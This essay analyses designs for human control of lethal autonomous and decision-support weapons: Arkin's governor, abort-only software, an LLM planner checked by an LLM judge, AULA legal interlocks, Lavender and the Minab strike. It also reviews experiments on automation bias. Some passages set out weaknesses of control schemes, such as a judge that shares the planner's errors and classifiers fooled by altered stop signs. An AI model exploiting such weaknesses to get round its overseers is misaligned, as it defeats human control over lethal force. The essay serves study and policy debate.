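*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype governor that sits between a robot's control software and its weapon. The control software proposes an action, such as firing at a convoy. One of the governor's two parts turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a cultural landmark". The other compares those statements with stored rules.

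A rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. The prohibition on attacking cultural property comes from the laws of war and applies on every mission. An obligation such as "enemy convoys must be engaged" comes from the rules of engagement for a particular mission. The governor permits force only if

C and not (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …) and D

Here C means that the robot's confidence in its classification of the target meets a threshold that people set before the mission, each P is a prohibition, each O is an obligation, and D means that the expected collateral damage is acceptable. Any prohibition that applies blocks the attack. If no obligation applies, force stays off even though nothing forbids it. If the robot's confidence is below the threshold, it can manoeuvre for a better look.

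Ordinary rules of engagement mostly state what soldiers may do, so requiring an obligation to fire makes the governor stricter. It also removes a choice, because a soldier who may fire can still decide not to, whereas the robot attacks that convoy once the governor's conditions are met, unless an operator intervenes.

### A cemetery and a convoy

Arkin's team tried the prototype on a simulated drone with orders to attack enemy troops and vehicles inside marked kill zones. In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. American forces faced a similar situation in 2006 and decided not to bomb. The drone classifies the fighters correctly and proposes to fire, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, where the attack is prohibited. The governor blocks the attack and reports which rule prohibited it.

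In the second scenario, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and there is an obligation to engage convoys, so the governor then estimates collateral damage using invented figures for each weapon. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance of destroying the convoy and endangers civilians within 20 feet. A 500-pound GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet.

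The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release points. It rejects those that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and accepts one that spares both but might kill the people in the taxi. Planners had rated the mission's targets two on a five-point scale of military necessity, a level that allows low collateral damage.

The program tries a weaker weapon only if it finds no acceptable release point for the stronger one, so in this case it never evaluated the Hellfire. If their chances of success were independent, the four Hellfires on the drone would have had a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of destroying the convoy, with much less danger to the taxi. A commander has a legal duty to choose means that spare civilians, and would at least have to weigh that option. Programmers could easily change the search, but in this version they had settled a question about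 civilian lives when they chose the order of the weapons.

### The operator's override

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes an override that lets the operator force an attack the governor has blocked or stop one it has allowed. Forcing a blocked attack requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off each rule the attack would break, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can stop an attack immediately and without explanation.

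Arkin and his co-authors thought it might be wise to leave out the power to force an attack, so that the system could err only by not firing. Leaving it out would also remove the way to correct a mistaken refusal to fire.

Using one override for both purposes is risky because the governor continually recalculates its answer. If an operator tries to stop an attack just after the governor has withdrawn permission, the override would reverse that answer and restore permission. The requirement for two people should prevent this, but a separate command that always means "stop" would be safer.

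Most of the human control in this design happens before the mission. Operators read each obligation that could lead the robot to fire, tick a box to accept it, and type their names to take responsibility. In the only test Arkin and colleagues reported, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the system displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. The test did not measure whether such warnings improve people's decisions, which the team left to further experiments. Arkin told Hyman, a technology writer, that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

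### Software that can only stop an attack

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) argue that Arkin's governor is too ambitious, because software that reasons about everything the law permits, including proportionality, has more opportunities to introduce fatal errors. They propose a much smaller program inside the weapon. People would choose the target in the usual way, and the software would abort the attack if it unexpectedly recognised a protected symbol, a protected site or a signal of surrender.

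For example, a missile could turn away when its camera detects a red cross on a roof, or when its target coordinates match those of a hospital on a stored list. The software can never propose a target or authorise an attack. It could help the defecting bomber crew only if it could recognise their signal of surrender.

| Error | Ethical governor | Software that can only stop an attack |
|---|---|---|
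| Attack on a marked hospital | Can prevent it | Can prevent it |
| Excessive harm to civilians who are not at a protected site | Can prevent it if the damage estimate is right | Cannot prevent it |
| Attack on a civilian lorry labelled as an enemy vehicle | Can cause it | Cannot cause it, but will usually let it through |
| Refusal of a lawful attack | Can cause it | Can cause it |

An enemy could exploit the software by painting red crosses on ammunition stores. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a war crime, and that the Red Cross could help to identify false symbols. The weapon would also respond only to protected objects that planners did not expect, so planners could still attack a site if they knew its symbol was false. But the software would then not protect a real hospital that planners had wrongly judged to be a fake.

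An enemy might also alter a symbol so that software misreads it. Researchers marked stop signs so that a classifier read every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed sign. Galliott and Scholz point out that another team's software, which first had to find the sign in the picture, recognised the same signs correctly every time. They accept that the question needs more research, and want the code and training images made public so that others can look for weaknesses.

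Even a program that can only stop attacks has a drawback, because it may stop lawful ones. Suppose planners order 1,000 strikes, of which 10 would hit protected sites they have failed to recognise. If the software stops seven of those 10 and also 2% of the 990 lawful strikes, or about 20, then about three-quarters of its interventions would be mistakes, and commanders might be tempted to switch it off.

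Such software may also make planners less careful. Galliott and Scholz (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, list complacency and the transfer of responsibility among its possible consequences. In the example above, the software misses three of the ten strikes that planners mistakenly plan on protected sites. If planners came to rely on it and made 34 such mistakes, it would miss about ten, as many as would go ahead without the software.

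### A language model that reads the rules

Someone has to translate each rule into formal logic before Arkin's governor can use it. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can work from rules written in English. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues tested this idea in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), using a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots.

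The system has 30 rules. One forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another requires a staged response to unknown vehicles: observe, identify, warn, and escalate only if the threat is confirmed. When a command arrives, a search program selects the three rules whose wording is most similar to it. One model receives those rules and the robots' positions and writes a plan. A second model, the judge, checks the plan before the robots carry it out.

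The researchers gave ten commands to each of four small, openly available models. The commands ranged from "Hold all positions" to a deliberate test of the rules, "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", which would leave the other gates unguarded. None was an order for the robots to fire.

Gemma-2B, the smallest model, succeeded on all ten commands and took 4.17 seconds on average. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight according to the judge, but only seven under a stricter check of whether the robots did exactly what the rules required. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst and failed every command that involved an unknown vehicle, several events at once or a conflict with the rules.

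Because there are only ten commands, each one changes a model's score by ten percentage points. Gemma's result shows that a small model can follow simple rules about guarding gates, but it reveals little about decisions to use force. The response time may suit a checkpoint, but it would use most of the five to ten seconds Phalanx has to destroy a missile.

The judge is the same model as the planner with different instructions, so it is likely to share some of the planner's errors of interpretation, although Solanki and colleagues call it independent. The paper reports no trial without the judge, so the results do not show how much the judge contributed.

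The search for relevant rules is another weak point. In the paper's example, an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate, and the search selects the rules on inspecting vehicles, verifying identity and protecting restricted zones, but not the rule on lethal force. The omission did no harm because the simulated robots could only observe, warn or block. In an armed system, the model should receive the most important prohibitions every time, however the command is worded.

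### Rules as executable clauses

Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) keeps the final check outside the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general system for tracing a machine's actions back to a legally responsible person. Drafters can pair a clause in ordinary language with an executable clause that is precise enough for software to apply with the same result every time. Before the machine acts, a component called the legal interlock runs the executable clauses and can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a person or pass it to a central system. A machine-learning component may make the result stricter, but it cannot turn a denial into permission.

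For a military system, the clauses would contain the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. Hardware inside the weapon could enforce limits on area, time and type of target without a radio link, and the weapon would lose its authority to use force when it reached a limit.

AULA can also require separate approvals, for example from a commander and a legal officer, before a designated class of engagement goes ahead. Each officer has a separately run interlock, which contributes its part of an electronic credential only when its own verdict is "allow". The weapon needs enough of these parts to fire, so a single hacked or faulty component could not authorise force. AULA can require two people even for an attack that breaks no rule, whereas Arkin requires them only to overrule a refusal.

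However, an interlock produces its verdict by running clauses that people wrote earlier, so two "allow" verdicts do not prove that two people have looked at the target, unless the clauses refer that decision to the officers. Even if both officers look, they may not check the same thing. Suppose each would approve 20% of attacks on wrongly labelled targets. If they check the label independently, both will approve only 4% of these attacks, but if the legal officer accepts the commander's label and considers only the law, 20% will still be approved.

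AULA's military example is a fictional exercise in which an unarmed search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains. Four clauses run on hardware inside the drone and block any manoeuvre outside the mission plan, while two more run on the central system when the radio link returns. The paper describes how this would work but gives no results. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations at a supercomputing centre to compare the harm done by software agents with and without AULA, and will report the results separately. They have left AULA's application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

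In experiments at Flinders University in Australia, researchers put a fixed layer of checks around language models that answered questions for government bodies. Without the checks, the highest and lowest refusal rates among ten models differed by 95.9 percentage points. With them, the difference fell to 21.9 points, and every model became more accurate about what to refuse. These results support keeping the rules outside the model, but the researchers limited their recommendations to single answers that advise people and excluded systems that act on their own.

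### When the label is wrong

The main objection to all these designs is that a rule such as "fire only if hostile intent is confirmed" takes the classification as its input. The software checks whether hostile intent is recorded as confirmed in its memory, but a person or another system has entered that record.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles approach a checkpoint and 10 carry attackers. A classifier labels nine of the 10 as hostile, along with about 20 (2%) of the 990 harmless vehicles. A gate that applies the rule perfectly would permit fire on all 29, including the 20 harmless ones. A robot with no gate would attack the same 29 if it fired at every vehicle labelled hostile.

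The gate helps only if it also uses information that did not go into the label. Suppose the rules also require a warning, which all attackers and a quarter of harmless drivers ignore. The gate would then permit fire on nine attackers and five harmless vehicles. But if the classifier had already treated failure to stop as a sign of hostile intent, the extra rule would remove far fewer mistakes. The Patriot software that misidentified the Tornado had likewise already used the missing transponder reply to classify it.

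No sensor measures hostile intent, so before software can apply a rule that requires confirmed hostile intent, someone has to decide which speeds, movements or unanswered warnings count as confirmation. That person is writing part of the classifier, even if the criteria are stored with the rules of engagement.

Missing information can also keep a prohibition from applying. Arkin's rule about cultural property blocks an attack when the governor has a statement that the target is near a landmark. If the map omits a mosque, the governor has no such statement, and the rule apparently does not block the attack. Force is off by default only when the missing evidence is for an obligation. Programmers could instead require confirmation that no protected site is nearby. Gaps in the map would then stop the attack, but in a poorly mapped city the robot might hardly ever be able to fire.

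Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate classification in the confusion of war was a major assumption of their research. In their scenarios, the drone always classified its targets correctly. Arkin argues that future robots may be able to tell targets apart better than people can. If so, a governor with an imperfect classifier could still make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Soldiers are the right comparison, but the simulations do not make it, because they include neither classification errors nor soldiers.

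Arkin and his colleagues also argue that a robot can wait for better evidence because it has no life to protect. They would not accept the robot's self-defence as a justification for civilian deaths. This would remove one way a wrong label could lead to an attack, although the robot could still defend nearby soldiers. A Patriot battery has a crew beside it, so a governor that accepted the label "anti-radiation missile" might still have allowed the battery to fire on the Tornado.

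Galliott and Scholz avoid part of the problem because their software never authorises an attack. If it misses a red cross, the result is no worse than it would have been without the software, as long as planners stay careful. AULA can reject sensor data that has been altered or whose source it cannot verify. This protects against tampering, but an authentic image of a farm lorry can still be labelled "missile launcher". The system would also record which data each engagement relied on, which an inquiry could use to find out how the mistake happened.

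### Putting proportionality into code

Some legal duties are fairly easy to write as conditions that software can check, such as whether a target is inside a kill zone. Proportionality is harder because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit.

Arkin's prototype used a table to set how much collateral damage the governor allowed at each of five levels of military necessity. It allowed none at level one, the lowest, low damage at level two, medium damage at levels three and four, and high damage at level five. The researchers made up these limits for the demonstration.

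For a real table, somebody would have to decide how many deaths count as "low" and how to combine deaths and damaged buildings in one score. The table would also need updating during the mission. If the convoy in the simulation had turned back towards its base and no longer threatened anyone, destroying it might have brought much less military advantage. The attack would have put the people in the taxi in the same danger, but a necessity rating set before the mission would still have allowed it.

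Solanki and colleagues avoid the calculation with a rule that limits the robots to watching and reporting whenever non-combatants are suspected to be present. The rule is easy to state, but it could prohibit most attacks in a town, including some that the law would permit. It also depends on the robots detecting the non-combatants.

Galliott and Scholz leave proportionality to the people who choose the target. Blycha and colleagues do something similar in AULA, where software may inform judgements of distinction and proportionality but the commander and legal officer must still make them. Their method of pairing clauses gives code a limited role. For example, drafters could keep the general duty in words and add an executable clause that forbids bombing within 500 metres of an occupied apartment block. Obeying that clause would not make an attack proportionate, because the bomb could still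 kill people in the street. The officers would have to find out who was there and judge whether the target was worth the harm, which they could do only with enough time and information for each target.

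## Lavender: human approval of targets proposed by a machine

Lavender is an Israeli military database. According to press reports, it marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups so that officers could approve them as bombing targets during the war that began in October 2023. This is ratification, because no attack goes ahead until an officer approves it. Intelligence officers who used the system say that approval often took about 20 seconds.

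Nearly everything public about Lavender comes from one investigation. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, published by the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. All six had served during the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. +972 shared their accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so The Guardian's parallel story is not independent confirmation. These anonymous officers are the source for the scores, the time per approval, the error rate and the limits on civilian deaths, and the military disputes much of what they said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

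### From a score to a name on a list

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) summarises reports that Lavender analyses patterns of phone calls and messages, connections on social media, and frequent changes of address. The software combines these into a score for each person and ranks people by how likely they are to pose a threat. Abraham describes a scale from 1 to 100 and a model trained on data about known militants. One officer said that the training data also included data on employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

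Some of these features probably became less informative as the war went on. A man who moves house every few days in peacetime may be hiding, but bombing and evacuation orders made most of Gaza's population move.

Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn a ranking into a list. One officer told Abraham that the number of targets changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that a broad definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. At its peak the list held as many as 37,000 people. In earlier operations, according to Fortune, the military had marked only senior operatives for assassination, and only after a thorough assessment. After October 2023 it extended the practice to the lowest ranks, which made it much harder to research each person.

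Abraham reports that the military gave officers general approval to use the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found that about 90% belonged to an armed group. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, gives the same figure as an error rate of 10%. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so wrongly marking only about one in 600 of those who did not belong to an armed group would produce that many errors.

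The accuracy measured from the sample also applies only to the cut-off in use when the staff drew the sample. Suppose commanders lower the cut-off, which adds 10,000 names, of which 60% are correct. The list then has 39,300 correct names out of 47,000, or about 84%, although nobody has changed the software.

### What the officer checked

Officers were not required to examine why the software had marked a person, or to look at the raw intelligence. One of Abraham's sources described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. He used the time to check the target was male, since the armed groups' military wings have no women.

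This check can catch only a few errors. It would miss, for example, a male teacher whose phone records resemble a militant's. Suppose 10 of every 100 marked people are wrongly marked, and two of those 10 are women. The officer removes the two women, but eight of the remaining 98 people are still wrongly marked, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 8%.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes a separate Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly used mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen target reached a given place. The place was often the family home. An anonymous officer quoted in International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* said the military bombed operatives at home "without hesitation, as a first option", because it was easier.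 Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and Abraham's sources said some strikes killed a family after the target had left.

The sources said the limit on civilian deaths depended on the target's rank. In the first weeks of the war, officers could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative, and on several occasions the military accepted more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. To estimate how many people were in a house, the military reportedly took the usual number of residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten residents was counted as having five.

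Because families tend to leave or stay together, an average of this kind can be wrong for almost every house in a district even when it is right for the district as a whole. Suppose the limit is 15 and a building normally has 30 residents. If half the district's residents have left, the estimate for the building is 15, which is within the limit. But if nobody in that building has left, the attack would put 30 people at risk. According to Abraham, the military had previously watched houses to check such estimates.

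### Three judgements in one approval

An attack on a person at home depends on three separate judgements, although an officer who approves a name from Lavender appears to make a single decision.

| Judgement | What reportedly settled it | What the 20-second check added |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person a member of an armed group? | Lavender's score and the cut-off | Whether the target was male |
| Is this the right person at this place? | Phone location data | At most, a sign that a woman was using the phone |
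| Is this attack proportionate? | A limit for each rank and an estimate of the residents | Nothing |

The reported error rate covers only mistakes about membership. If 90% of the people on the list are members and the target is at home in 80% of strikes (an invented figure), 72% of strikes reach a member, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. Membership of Hamas in a broad sense also does not by itself make a person a lawful target, since a clerk or police officer in Gaza's government is normally a civilian.

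The approving officer had the least part in judging proportionality. A limit of 15 or 20 deaths for every junior operative is a form of pre-authorisation, because a commander sets it before anyone knows which operative, house or neighbours it will apply to. Like the table in Arkin's prototype, the limit cannot reflect the military advantage of a particular attack, which may be very small when the target is a low-ranking member asleep at home.

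### The Israeli military's account

The military denied the central claim on the day the investigation appeared, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, as quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

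In the statement, which the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces from The Guardian, the military also said that the database was not a list of operatives it could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Four days later, its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about suspected Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024).

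Parts of the two accounts are compatible. A database can cross-reference phone records and sort people by a score, and officers could have skipped an examination that their directives required. The factual dispute is mostly about practice, and neither side has published the evidence that would settle it, such as logs of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected. Six officers cannot establish how everyone used the system, but they did the work themselves and their descriptions are specific. The directives show what the military expected of its analysts, which is weaker evidence than the officers' descriptions of what happened in the first weeks of the war.

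### Minutes per target

In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit described the problem that such software was meant to solve, a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them. Progressive Hub's *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign* quotes the book. Software can rapidly increase the number of targets found, but officers can approve more of them only if the military assigns more officers or each officer spends less time per target.

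Suppose an officer has eight hours, or 480 minutes, in a shift for approvals. The average time for each target is 480 minutes divided by the number of targets.

| Targets in the shift | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 16 | 30 minutes |
| 60 | 8 minutes |
| 240 | 2 minutes |
| 1,440 | 20 seconds |

Suppose that a proper review takes 25 minutes: ten to read the intelligence on membership, five to confirm the location and ten to consider who else is in the building. The officer can finish 19 in the shift. If 60 targets arrive, 41 must wait, go to somebody else or receive a shorter review. A commander who asks why only 19 targets were ready is in effect asking for shorter reviews.

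At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At 30 minutes each, the list would take about 2,300 shifts, which 50 officers could complete in six and a half weeks. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so the real workload was smaller. An army at war might struggle to spare 50 trained analysts, but the calculation suggests that the 20-second approvals resulted not only from the size of the list but also from decisions about staffing and how quickly to attack.

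More time does not guarantee a better decision, because the officer, like the Patriot crews, also needs evidence other than the machine's label. Even with such evidence, people may defer to a machine's advice, a tendency researchers have studied in controlled experiments.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials.

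The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the military area, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field. In 2019, an American analyst recorded changes to the site, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as military. The targeting staff reportedly used images about seven years old.

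The AI is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines more than 150 sources of data. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that in that war Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested weapons and directions of attack. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

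None of these accounts says that AI classified the school as a military site. The label was already in the database, and people reportedly assumed, wrongly, that software would detect that it was out of date. This explanation is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources in March who said people were at fault. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report that the targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency", which would mean that the problem was not simply a missing warning.

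Few official findings have been published. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The Pentagon had not released its own report by mid-October 2026, when an official said the investigation was still going on, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The finding of over-reliance on AI therefore comes from unnamed officials, who attribute it to the investigators along with findings of outdated images, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and a shortened schedule.

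US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This rate does not show how long anyone had to review a target, because many people had prepared the list beforehand. A longer review of the Minab file might not have saved the school. Semafor pointed out that reviewers who did not compare new satellite images with old ones had little reason to doubt the label. They needed the analyst's note or a recent photograph as well as more time.

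### Whether decision support needs its own rules

Lavender and Maven are usually called decision support systems, software that gives people information or recommendations for a decision they then make. Such systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system because a person intervenes before the attack. The mandate of the main UN talks on autonomous weapons covers only weapons, and no international forum deals specifically with decision support.

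One position is that no special rules are necessary. The laws of war already bind whoever approves an attack, whether the target came from a spreadsheet, an informer or a machine-learning model. Revised US targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed in an article carried by NDTV, holds commanders responsible for following the law whatever automated tool they use. On this view, an officer who approves a bombing after checking only the target's sex has broken an existing duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and a new treaty would add little.

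Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain why a person's formal decision to approve a target may not be enough. A false identification by an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack, whereas a false recommendation by decision-support software does harm only if a person accepts it. But speed and automation bias can reduce that person to a passive approver, and the software then effectively works as an autonomous weapon. They also note that the same equipment can belong to either category. Patriot, an air defence system, is decision support when its operator fires and an autonomous weapon in automatic mode.

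If a rule applied only to autonomous weapons, a military could therefore exempt a system by adding an officer who approves every target in 20 seconds, without making the identification of targets any more accurate.

Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. This clearly covers autonomous weapons, but it is less clear whether it covers a program that ranks people. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it does if the program is built into a weapon or influences how forces use one. Lavender as the officers described it would meet the second condition, but the database the military described might not.

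Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for governments. Governments could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on a decade of expertise but might overload those talks, since militaries also use such software for supplies and forecasts. They could start a separate process, which could also consider surveillance and privacy but would take years to establish and might produce rules that conflict with those for weapons. Or they could leave the subject to general discussions of military AI, which are flexible but unlikely to produce detailed safeguards. Blanchard and Bruun think any of these is defensible and recommend that states consider a dedicated process.

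Wood and colleagues object to rules or criticism aimed at military "AI" as a whole. Software that translates intercepted calls can make the same mistakes as software that nominates targets, but the second kind also lets people hand over the decision about whom to kill. Their argument supports rules for specific functions. For target nomination, these might specify which evidence the approving officer must see, who judges proportionality, and how many targets one officer may handle in a shift. US policy, for comparison, sets no minimum time for a decision.

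American doctrine may be moving towards requiring less human approval. The revision, which the Pentagon adopted in April 2026 without announcing it, anticipates a change from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If monitoring means only a veto, the officer with 60 targets and time to review 19 would let the other 41 attacks go ahead unreviewed, whereas those attacks would not happen if each one needed approval.

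## Experiments on how well people check a machine's identification

An officer who must approve every target protects people only by rejecting the targets the machine misidentified. Experimenters can measure how often officers do this in a simulation, because they know which identifications are false. In algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement.

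### A robot whose advice was random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A tick on a photograph stood for enemies and a tilde (~) for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which one it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

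The robot's introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes. It did not actually process the photographs. Its program made it agree with the participant in half the rounds and disagree in the other half, whatever the right answer was.

| | Students | Online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 135 | 423 |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
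| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Acted against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after a disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online volunteers were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. When the robot agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer, so accuracy over all the rounds fell by only about half as much as the table shows.

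The participants may have been reasonable to defer, since they had little confidence in their first answers and the online volunteers rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is right 65% of the time should usually defer to an adviser who is right 90% of the time. The participants' mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was skilled, and they could not discover this because nobody told them which answers were correct. An officer who never learns which of a system's past targets were wrong has the same difficulty.

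The task was also unusually hard to check. Once the symbol had disappeared, nothing in the photograph showed whether the target was an enemy or a civilian, so participants could compare the robot's opinion only with their own memory. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task as a model of how armed forces identify targets. The experiment shows how readily people give up an uncertain judgement, even when a simulated killing depends on it. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

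### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) gave participants an identification they could check. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten or seven seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

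An adviser then offered an opinion. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The rates in the robot experiments are much higher, but they count only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Advice that is right half the time also disagrees with people half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser had supported, they changed their answers in up to about 46% of disagreements.

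Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's experience with AI, based on their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and use of it. The estimated probability of switching answers after the AI's advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

Half the advice was right, however, so switching less did not necessarily mean judging better. There is some evidence that experience also improved judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share who used the algorithm's advice correctly rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as experience increased. But few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

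### Cadets and soldiers

Results from later experiments with military participants are less alarming. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did on the aircraft task in May 2025. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

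Military training may explain the gap, but the study cannot confirm this because the two groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% of their practice answers correct compared with 52% for the civilians, although the statistical model adjusts for this.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion is more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high, because they counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers to match it. The rejections therefore seem to include people whose first answer was already right.

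The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found no automation bias. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky adds that the difference disappeared when the information was more detailed, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

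This result contradicts the belief that soldiers trust a machine more than a colleague. It is weaker evidence about whether they catch a machine's mistakes. An officer who approved 90% of the targets proposed by colleagues and 80% of those proposed by software would be averse to software, but might still approve most of its errors. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations, but extra approvals are an improvement only if the targets are genuine.

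The finding is also hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers said about approving Lavender's targets in 20 seconds. Both accounts could be right about their own settings, since participants in an experiment have no commander pressing them for more targets.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed cadets in Australia videos of a stranger approaching a comrade and producing a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse. Some videos had labels like those image-recognition software produces, either correct or incorrect, and others had none. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they blurred and darkened the videos for another 27 cadets,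 but again found no significant effect. With so few participants, they could have missed a modest effect.

People may be warier of a machine's advice about what to do than of its advice about what an object is. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none said they had followed it blindly. The Israeli participants' reluctance grew with the expected harm to civilians. In Holbrook's experiments, by contrast, most people accepted the robot's opinion about a fact. If this pattern is real, an operator could be sceptical about the response decision and still approve the wrong attack because they had already accepted the classification.

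### What the operator's check adds

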